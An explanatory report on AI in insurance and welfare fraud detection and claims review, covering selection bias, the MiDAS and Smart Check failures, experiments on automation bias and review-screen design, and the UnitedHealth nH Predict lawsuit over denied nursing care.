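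*InfDetect* (2020) describes a fraud system for e-commerce insurance. Its developers had a few confirmed frauds and many claims of unknown status, and they drew further training examples from claims with "no observable risk". If an insurer counts uninvestigated claims as honest, its model can show a difference in fraud between groups where none exists. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 claims and a 2% fraud rate. The insurer investigates 200 claims at random in the first town and 20 in the second, so it finds about four frauds in the first and probably none or one in the second. A model trained with the remaining claims labelled honest will give the first town higher scores. Investigators will then look there more often and find more fraud, which seems to confirm the scores.

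Leaving out the uninvestigated claims avoids this mistake, but the insurer may still never get the evidence it needs to correct the model. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show that when an insurer updates its model from investigated claims alone, the usual updating formulas remain correct as long as it selects claims using only what it has already observed. But if the model starts out underrating staged leaks and the insurer always investigates the highest scores, nobody will investigate a staged leak and the model will go on underrating them.

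One proposed way to learn about low-scoring claims is a weighted lottery, in which a claim's chance of investigation is proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim at 0.40 is 20 times as likely to be picked as one at 0.02, but either could be. In simulations, the lottery appeared to recover the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, while always picking the highest scores could fail to do so. The simulations assume that fraud follows a fairly simple formula, and the general conditions under which the lottery works are still a conjecture. Regardless of either limitation, an insurer can't learn about claims it never examines.

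An insurer can also keep its cut-off and add a purely random sample of the claims below it. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining risk profiles with random samples when a Dutch city re-examines welfare recipients.

Random investigation costs money and finds little. If the first insurer moved 65 of its 650 investigations to random claims below the cut-off, it would miss as many as 16 frauds it would otherwise have caught, and would probably find none among the random claims. A small sample can also be falsely reassuring. Although 40 of the 9,350 claims below the cut-off are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has more than a one-in-four chance of containing none, so the insurer would need to build up the sample over months or years. It can spare claimants most of the burden by paying first and checking the file afterwards.

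### Michigan's MiDAS

An insurer that denied every claim above its cut-off would, in the 2% example, wrongly accuse 490 people to catch 160. Michigan's unemployment agency did something close to this between October 2013 and August 2015, with a computer system called MiDAS. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the system compared claimants' statements with their employers', and that a mismatch could lead to a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. The agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average.

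Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 the computer had started and then passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The better-known reversal rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.

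The published figures don't show how much of the difference between 85% and 44% is due to the investigators. The agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so the investigators may have received stronger cases. The figures also cover only people who ended up with a fraud penalty, which leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. If 85% of the flags sent to investigators were wrong, as in the automatic group, the investigators must have caught about 86% of the wrong flags to end up with 44%, assuming they cleared nobody who was guilty. But if only 44% of their flags were wrong at the start, they could have produced the same result by approving everything.

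Involving staff was nowhere near enough to prevent wrong fraud determinations. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains much of why. In 72% of the reversed cases that had some staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, even while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the computer will make the same mistake, however carefully they read the file.

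Bad data may have contributed too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a data import fault, which meant the system often lacked information it needed. An investigator with the same incomplete file would also have struggled unless they contacted the claimant. In 15% of the reversals in the interim report, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new.

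The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch between two records can reveal an overpayment, but it is very weak evidence of intent. Insurers likewise can't infer much about intent from a wrong date on a receipt. By 2024, the people affected had waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024).

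### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would flag fewer people and be right more often.

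The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

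The city also tested for bias before it used the model on real cases. Lighthouse Reports' analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows that the result depended on the measure. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

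In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. Investigations increased, and the applications it flagged were hardly any more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers had picked. Bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city ended the project that November.

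The pilot is a weaker comparison between the model and caseworkers than it first appears. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person would review the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two side by side. The Algorithm Register supports Lighthouse's account, stating that the model labelled every application, although staff could still refer ones it had not flagged. The benchmark was therefore probably the caseworkers' earlier record, and the mix of applicants may have changed between then and the pilot.

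A difference in base rates probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample tends to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but Lighthouse has no such simple explanation for the new bias. When the city dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

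### Analysts with and without a score

Two experiments compared working fraud analysts' decisions with and without a fraud score. Both used card payments at the same large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide those in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that three analysts became faster but less accurate once they could see the model's score. However, the researchers had chosen a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real fraud rate of 15% in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They also let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal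 work. Each condition covered 500 payments.

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Honest payments wrongly treated as fraud | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Fraudulent payments caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

With the score, analysts wrongly stopped about a third fewer payments from honest customers and caught about as much fraud as before. The money lost through mistakes did not change significantly, because the retailer loses much more from a missed fraud than from a blocked sale. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time.

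Much of the time saved came from asking for fewer second opinions. The researchers counted each one as an extra 600 seconds, so the drop from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. They also assumed that the senior analyst always got the answer right.

The different fraud rates probably explain part of the conflict between the two experiments. A score that is accurate when 15% of payments are fraudulent will be too low when half of them are, and analysts who trust it will approve too many. But with three analysts, neither result is very reliable. In both experiments the analysts worked without the score first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in the second.

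Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested explanations listing the six facts that most influenced each score. These slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and lists of randomly chosen facts worked about as well. The analysts still felt more confident with the real explanations. Rasmussen, whose company sells fraud tools to insurers, argues that handlers who get an unexplained score still have to do the checking themselves. He wants tools to show the evidence itself, such as a conflict between a photograph and the claimant's timeline. That would give an investigator something to check with the claimant or the plumber, which a list of influential facts does not.

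## Setting up the handler's review of an AI recommendation

An insurer that sends a claim to a handler has to decide what the handler sees first, how the AI's recommendation appears on the screen, and how easy it is to disagree. These choices can strengthen or weaken automation bias, which has several causes. Handlers may stop checking because the AI is usually right and checking takes effort. They may fear blame if they reject its recommendation and turn out to be wrong. They may also read the file with the AI's conclusion in mind and overlook evidence that conflicts with it. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, training handlers to be sceptical won't help much if a manager questions every override.

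### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

The handler can decide the claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, then confirm or change that decision. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, used this order in a field experiment on loan applications. The four conditions varied whether evaluators received limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, for both approvals and denials.

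All the evaluators judged first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had seen the recommendation from the start. But a first judgment is still useful, because it lets the insurer see how the handler came to agree with the AI. If a handler writes "sudden leak" and then switches to the AI's "slow seepage", the AI changed their mind. If the handler sees the AI's answer first and accepts it, nobody can tell whether they checked the file or copied the answer. Judging first takes longer, though, because the handler has to read the whole file even when the answer is obvious.

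A third option is to show the AI's answer only when the handler asks for it. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting software choose when to show the answer, in two studies with 545 people. In one study, people sorted honest emails from fraudulent ones. They followed the AI 96% of the time when they had asked for its answer and 85% when it appeared unasked, but accuracy was about the same (83% and 82%). In the other, people identified noisy images and did slightly better when the software chose (80% against 77%). People who ask for advice tend to take it, so showing the answer only on request does not clearly protect against automation bias.

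A sensible compromise is to require handlers to make a first judgment on every claim the AI proposes to deny, where mistakes do the most harm, and on a random sample of the others.

### Showing a score or a recommendation

A screen can show a handler a 30% chance that a leak was gradual, or it can recommend paying the claim. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, using about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there set bail by phone in a few minutes. Court staff could tell them whether a defendant had a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it didn't change how risk was calculated. The law made no recommendation for high-risk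 defendants, so they could serve as a comparison group.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that increase came from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

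For judges who already knew the risk level, the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation for its effect is that a judge who followed it could share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. For example, the recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature wanted. An insurer's software has less authority than a legislature, though a handler may well treat its recommendations as the view of management.

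McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this pressure by treating the recommendation as a default. A person who departs from it and turns out to be wrong faces an extra personal penalty, such as an audit or a reprimand, that they would not face for the same mistake if they had followed the advice.

To apply the model to claims, let q be the handler's estimate of the probability that a claim is invalid, after taking the AI's advice into account. Let D be the cost of a wrongful denial, W the cost of a wrongful payment, and E the extra personal cost of paying against the AI's advice and being wrong. If the AI recommends denial, paying has an expected cost of q(W + E) and denying has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. The handler therefore pays only when:

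q ≤ D/(D + W + E)

Suppose D and W are both £1,000. With no personal cost, the handler pays whenever the claim is at least as likely to be valid as not. If E is also £1,000, the limit falls from 50% to 33%. A handler who thinks there is a 40% chance that the claim is invalid will now deny it, even though they believe it is probably valid. They may have understood the file fully, so more training wouldn't change the decision. The insurer would have to reduce E, for example by auditing accepted recommendations as often as overrides.

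A bare score may exert much less pressure. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions where showing a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But admissions staff differ from bail judges in many other ways, so the form of the advice may not be the main reason the results differ.

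There is also good evidence for simple advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Specialists given a 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

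In that experiment, the specialists' own reading of the application added no information beyond what the AI already had, so the main effect of stronger advice was to stop them from replacing good answers with worse ones. A plain recommendation is therefore best for claims where the handler has no more evidence than the AI, but many of those claims don't need a handler. Where the handler is there to find out something new, for example by phoning the plumber, a score or a statement of what is uncertain is probably safer.

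### Withholding advice on some claims

The AI can also give no answer on some claims. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of defaults, a "don't know" option helps when the algorithm is unsure. The person learns that the case is doubtful and can use their own information without fear of contradicting the advice.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, the same two researchers, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), later tested several kinds of advice in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant judged 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, but the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them.

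| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Most accurate for non-engineers only | 81.6% |
| Most accurate for all applicants, silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Most accurate for non-engineers, silent on some types | 80.1% |

The algorithm that was most accurate on its own was the least helpful of the four. Participants did best with advice designed for the applicants they were unsure about, and they often correctly overrode it for engineers. An insurer could likewise tune its recommendations to the claims that handlers tend to get wrong. This would be harder because handlers rarely have what the participants had, which was a chart of the whole applicant pool and exact knowledge of what information the algorithm lacked.

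Giacchetta and colleagues trained software to predict when advice would improve a person's decision. They first tested it on existing records of people's decisions with and without AI help. When classifying emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw the AI's answer. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the software selected up to 30% of emails on which to show the answer. Showing it on the emails that were hardest for the software to classify never beat giving no advice, because advice doesn't necessarily help in hard cases. On images, always showing the advice raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and showing it selectively added only about one more point.

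Whether to withhold advice therefore depends on the task. To find out, an insurer would need to randomly show or hide the AI's answer on each claim, then compare the handlers' decisions.

### Showing the AI's reasons

In the loan experiment, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but they were right more often when they did disagree. Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons contradicted one another, but disagreeing too often made their decisions worse.

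Suppose, for example, that an AI makes 1,000 pay-or-deny recommendations and gets 50 wrong. If handlers override 60 and are right about 25 of them, they fix 25 mistakes and create 35. If they override 60 and are right about 40, they fix 40 and create 20. If they become more suspicious and override 200, they could fix 45 of the AI's 50 mistakes and still leave the insurer worse off, because they would also reverse 155 correct recommendations.

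But reasons didn't always help. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research page, they improved the joint decisions when evaluators had rich information and made them worse when information was limited. Evaluators with limited information may have had no way to check a plausible reason. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, also found that information mattered at a large Asian microloan company. Human review reduced defaults, compared with the machine's decisions alone, only when evaluators had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

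Card-fraud analysts, by contrast, gained nothing from the lists of influential facts that Amarasinghe and colleagues showed them. This may be partly because they saw the score and the list together, whereas Wang and colleagues' evaluators had already formed their own view. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

One theoretical argument favours hiding the AI's reasons. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Decision-Makers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of disagreement. The AI may have noticed something the person missed, or the two may interpret the same fact differently. People are more willing to give way when they think they missed something, and they may assume this when they can't see the AI's reasons. The model implies that hiding the reasons can make the AI more persuasive, and can make decisions more accurate when people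 worry about their careers. An insurer would want a more persuasive AI only if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with a handler. Hiding the reasons would also remove the contradictions that helped the loan evaluators.

In claims, the screen could show the evidence itself, as Rasmussen suggests. If it puts a link to the photograph of staining next to the sentence in the plumber's invoice about a split connector, the handler can see a contradiction in seconds.

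### Allowing enough time

An early experiment on reviewers' effort found that better AI can make reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, accepted its choices more readily and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

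In Dell'Acqua's model, this results from the reviewer's choice about effort. Suppose a careful check always finds the right answer, but takes effort that the reviewer values at a tenth of a correct decision. The reviewer will check only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 15% on every case, the reviewer always checks and every decision is correct. If it is 5%, the reviewer never checks and 5% of decisions are wrong. Real checks aren't perfect, so the weaker AI is less attractive in practice than in the model.

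Later evidence supports the claim about effort more than the claim that worse AI is better. Lu's page describes a purchasing experiment at a Chinese environmental technology firm, where buyers who saw AI recommendations put in less effort and costs rose. But the loan evaluators improved on an algorithm that was already very accurate, so a good AI doesn't always make reviewers careless. Giving handlers a worse AI would also be an odd remedy, because the insurer would depend on them to catch more mistakes. The insurer would do better to make checking easier and to automate claims where a check isn't worth the handler's time.

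A handler who has six minutes per claim will rarely make a 15-minute call to the plumber, whatever the guidance says. Tired reviewers also add less. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decided after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers' contribution to profit fell with mental fatigue and rose with the soft information they collected, which is knowledge that doesn't fit neatly into a database. *Discussion* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that the researchers had to estimate what the lender would have earned by following the AI. They assumed the same risk of default even where the officer had changed the terms of the loan, so the size of the contribution is uncertain.

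An insurer can work out which check would catch the most likely error on each type of claim and allow time for it. It also needs to avoid making it quicker to accept the AI's recommendation than to override it. If accepting takes one minute and overriding takes 20, a handler with a full queue has a strong reason to accept. Staff targets that count closed files or agreement with the AI add to that pressure.

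### Deciding who may override

Some freedom to depart from a model can be valuable. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a randomly chosen half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and found that the discretion helped. But the loan experiment shows that people can disagree too much, so an insurer may reasonably want a second person to approve some decisions.

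The usual approval rule requires a supervisor to approve overrides but not acceptances. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that raises E, the handler's personal penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It also means that supervisors review claims a handler has already thought about, while mistaken recommendations that a tired handler accepted go through without review. A better rule bases the need for approval on the decision itself. For example, the insurer could require approval for every denial above £500 and every payment above £10,000, whether or not the handler and the AI agreed.

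The purchasing experiment tested a different arrangement, in which only managers saw the AI's recommendations. Buyers then put in more effort, partly because they knew a manager could compare their work with the AI's. In claims, a handler could decide without seeing the AI's recommendation, and the supervisor could look closely at the files where the two differ. But neither person would notice a mistake that the handler and the AI had both made.

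It also matters who gives the second opinion. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes a method for predicting whether some experts are likely to disagree with an AI's assessment and recommending one of them for a second opinion. For the kitchen claim, that might be a former plumber who often interprets staining differently. This is meant to produce a serious case against the AI's answer, which the next free supervisor may not provide. The expert can still be wrong, so someone has to decide between the two opinions.

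### Recording a reason

Kentucky judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk", yet the recommendation still had a large effect. Making overrides easy therefore isn't enough to remove a default's influence, and a longer form would probably strengthen it. If only overrides need a written reason, each disagreement takes handlers a few more minutes of typing and produces a statement that someone may later use against them.

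The insurer can remove this difference by asking the handler to record the cause of loss, the policy term and the document that best supports the decision in every review. Choosing the cause from a fixed list makes the records easy to count, and a line of free text leaves room for details that fit no category, such as a plumber's remark. The system can automatically store the handler's first judgment, the AI's recommendation and the final decision.

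Such a record also makes it harder for handlers to skip the review. They can click "agree" without opening the file, but they have to look through it to name the document that shows seepage. They could still copy the AI's citation, which is another reason to ask for their judgment first.

### A review screen for a disputed claim

Suppose the owner in the kitchen claim asks for £1,900 and the AI recommends denial because the photographs show old staining at the back of the cabinet. The claim is valid, because the staining came from a leak that a previous owner repaired, and the plumber's invoice records that the connector split.

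The first version of the screen shows "Deny: gradual seepage" at the top, above a summary that leaves out the invoice. The handler has six minutes. They can accept the denial with one click, but an override opens a form and goes to a supervisor. To overturn the denial, the handler would have to open the invoice unprompted, doubt a system whose recommendations are usually right, and fall behind on their other files. The table shows what the handler or a supervisor could catch if the insurer changed one feature at a time.

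| Feature | Change | What someone can now catch |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The handler reads the documents and records a cause before the AI's answer appears | The handler's "split connector" conflicts with the AI's "seepage" |
| Form of the answer | The screen shows a 65% chance of seepage instead of "deny" | The cause is still in doubt |
| Reasons | The screen links the photograph and the invoice | The evidence for seepage conflicts with the plumber's account |
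| Time | The handler has 25 minutes for disputed causes | The plumber confirms by phone that the stain was old and dry |
| Approval | A supervisor checks every denial above £500 | The handler accepted a mistaken denial |
| Record | Every decision needs a supporting document | Only the stain supports the denial |

The changes work better together. A handler who notices the conflict but has no time to phone may still deny the claim, and one who has 25 minutes but sees only "deny" may not know what to ask. If the fuller review costs an extra £30 and a wrongful denial costs £10,000, as in the earlier routing example, the review pays for itself if it prevents one wrongful denial in about 330 claims. The same review would seldom be worthwhile for a claim that the AI proposes to pay.

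The second screen also has to let the AI correct the handler. Suppose instead that the file contains a surveyor's report from four months earlier describing a steady drip under the same sink, but the handler skims past it and records a sudden leak. When the AI's answer appears with a link to that page, the handler should change their mind. If the plumber had mentioned the drip only on the phone and nobody had noted the call, no screen design would help the handler or the AI find it.

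## Showing that a person decided when a claim is denied

If the insurer pays the kitchen claim in full, the owner has no reason to ask who decided, but if it refuses, the owner will want to know whether anybody read the plumber's invoice. Contracts and laws often require a qualified person to make or review a denial, but they rarely require this for a payment.

The insurer's word is also weaker evidence when it denies a claim, because it keeps the money. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives an example. In October 2022 CVS, which owns the health insurer Aetna, estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000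 each. Many of those denials may have been right, but when a company gains this much from a denial, a signature alone is not enough to show that someone thought about it.

### Records of a review

The insurer should at least be able to name the person who denied the claim and state their qualifications and their authority to reject the AI's recommendation. These details don't show that the person looked at the file. An access log can show which documents they opened and when, but not how carefully they read them.

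The time a file stayed open does not prove that a handler reviewed it, because a file can be open for 25 minutes with nobody in front of it. But a very short time is strong evidence that the handler did not review the claim properly. The insurer can show what the handler changed by comparing the stored first judgment, recommendation and final decision.

Suppose two handlers deny the kitchen claim. The first opens the AI's summary at 10:02 and accepts the denial 40 seconds later, so the log shows only that a person clicked a button. The second opens the photographs and the invoice, records the cause as "split connector", and then sees that the AI recorded "seepage". This handler phones the plumber and denies the claim at 10:31, with a note of the call. The second handler may still be wrong, but the owner can dispute the particular reason given.

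Even a full log of one review leaves out the pressure on the reviewer. A handler might spend half an hour on a file knowing that their manager will mark them down for disagreeing with the AI. An insurer that wants to prove its reviewers are independent therefore also has to produce records of their targets, training and appraisals.

### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

A Minnesota lawsuit over Medicare Advantage depends on this kind of proof. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the health cover that the US government guarantees to people over 65, and receive a set payment for each member. After a fall or a stroke, a member may leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. The insurer has to decide how long to keep paying for the stay.

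UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a tool called nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth runs. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe how it works in a 2023 article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. It also estimates how much the patient will recover and how much help they will need at home.

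Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only there. The insurer has to decide whether the particular patient meets these conditions, and an estimate based on similar patients doesn't establish that. The estimate may be right on average but badly wrong for someone whose wound becomes infected.

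Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's estate and other members sued in November 2023. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that they paid for a promised review of their claims and that the company used nH Predict instead. They say they would have paid less for the insurance had they known.

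In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that only medical directors, who are physicians, deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, and trains new directors for eight to twelve weeks.

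The algorithm could still affect denials even if all of that is true. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator has the final say on the dates. Every review is another chance for the company to stop paying. If each review carried a 5% risk of a wrongful denial, a patient who had five would face a risk of about 23%. A medical director who never saw the prediction would still be deciding cases that came up for review earlier because of it.

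Ross and Herman also report a case that links an estimate more directly to a denial. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had shattered her shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she couldn't dress herself or use the toilet alone. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative".

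Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case can't prove how UnitedHealth treated Lokken. But it shows that a physician can sign a denial while relying on the algorithm. The written reasons nearly settled how the decision was made, which a record of who signed would not have done.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the original lawsuit because he found that federal Medicare law had displaced those claims. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both rest on coverage documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether those people made the decision, without having to decide whether Lokken needed more care. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise even if its algorithm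 was very accurate.

### Targets for following the algorithm

STAT later reported that naviHealth had pressured its staff to follow the predictions. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* summarises STAT's finding that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who strayed from the projections could lose their jobs. Potter gives the same percentage and dates the target to 2023. A naviHealth spokesperson, quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, says the length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", which is hard to reconcile with a target of staying within 1% of them.

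For a patient with a projected stay of 15 days, 1% is less than four hours. If the target applies to a coordinator's patients as a group, there is slightly more room for individual differences. A coordinator with 100 such patients has a projected total of 1,500 days and can depart from it by 15 days. If ten of the patients develop complications and each need ten extra days, the coordinator can miss the target by a wide margin, send those ten home too early, or cut at least 85 days from the other 90 patients' stays.

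Each choice gives a different override rate. If the coordinator sends everyone home on the projected day, the rate is zero, and a manager could read this as proof that the algorithm is excellent. If the coordinator gives ten patients more time and shortens the stays of 20 others to compensate, the rate is 30%, which looks like vigorous human review. But the coordinator made two-thirds of those overrides only to meet the target. An override rate normally reflects both the AI and its reviewers, though the two are hard to separate. With such a target, it mostly reflects how staff chose to meet it.

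The target can also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff make patients leave on the projected day to meet the target, actual stays will match the projections. If naviHealth then adds those stays to its database, later projections will be based partly on them, as though they showed how long such patients need to stay.

### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce

The plaintiffs asked for documents on all of this. UnitedHealth objected that much of it was irrelevant to a contract dispute. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted some requests and refused others (*Order*, 9 March 2026). The table gives the main points. Post-acute care means care after a hospital stay.

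| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins did not order |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Procedures and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| nH Predict | All documents analysing or discussing it, its goals and expected benefits, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
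| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Material on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff | Appraisals, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
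| Oversight | The names of its AI Review Board's members, and the board's documents on nH Predict | |
| Reviewers | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members | The same for every member of the proposed class |

The court's refusal to order UnitedHealth to produce the source code probably hurts the plaintiffs less than it might seem. The code could help an expert test whether the predictions are accurate, but it can't show what a medical director did with them. Appraisals and disciplinary records can show whether staff were free to disagree, and the plaintiffs can now identify the people who handled 300 members' cases. UnitedHealth had argued that identifying everyone involved across the class would mean naming thousands of current and former employees.

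In the order, Elkins ruled on what the plaintiffs may see and left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, but she extended the deadline in *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

On 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), she let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine generally stops customers from claiming damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. The defence matters because one way the plaintiffs measure their loss is by how much they overpaid in premiums. She also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other extensions. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs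 had until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case would be ready for trial in about December 2027, though both dates could slip. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

### Denial rates at UnitedHealthcare

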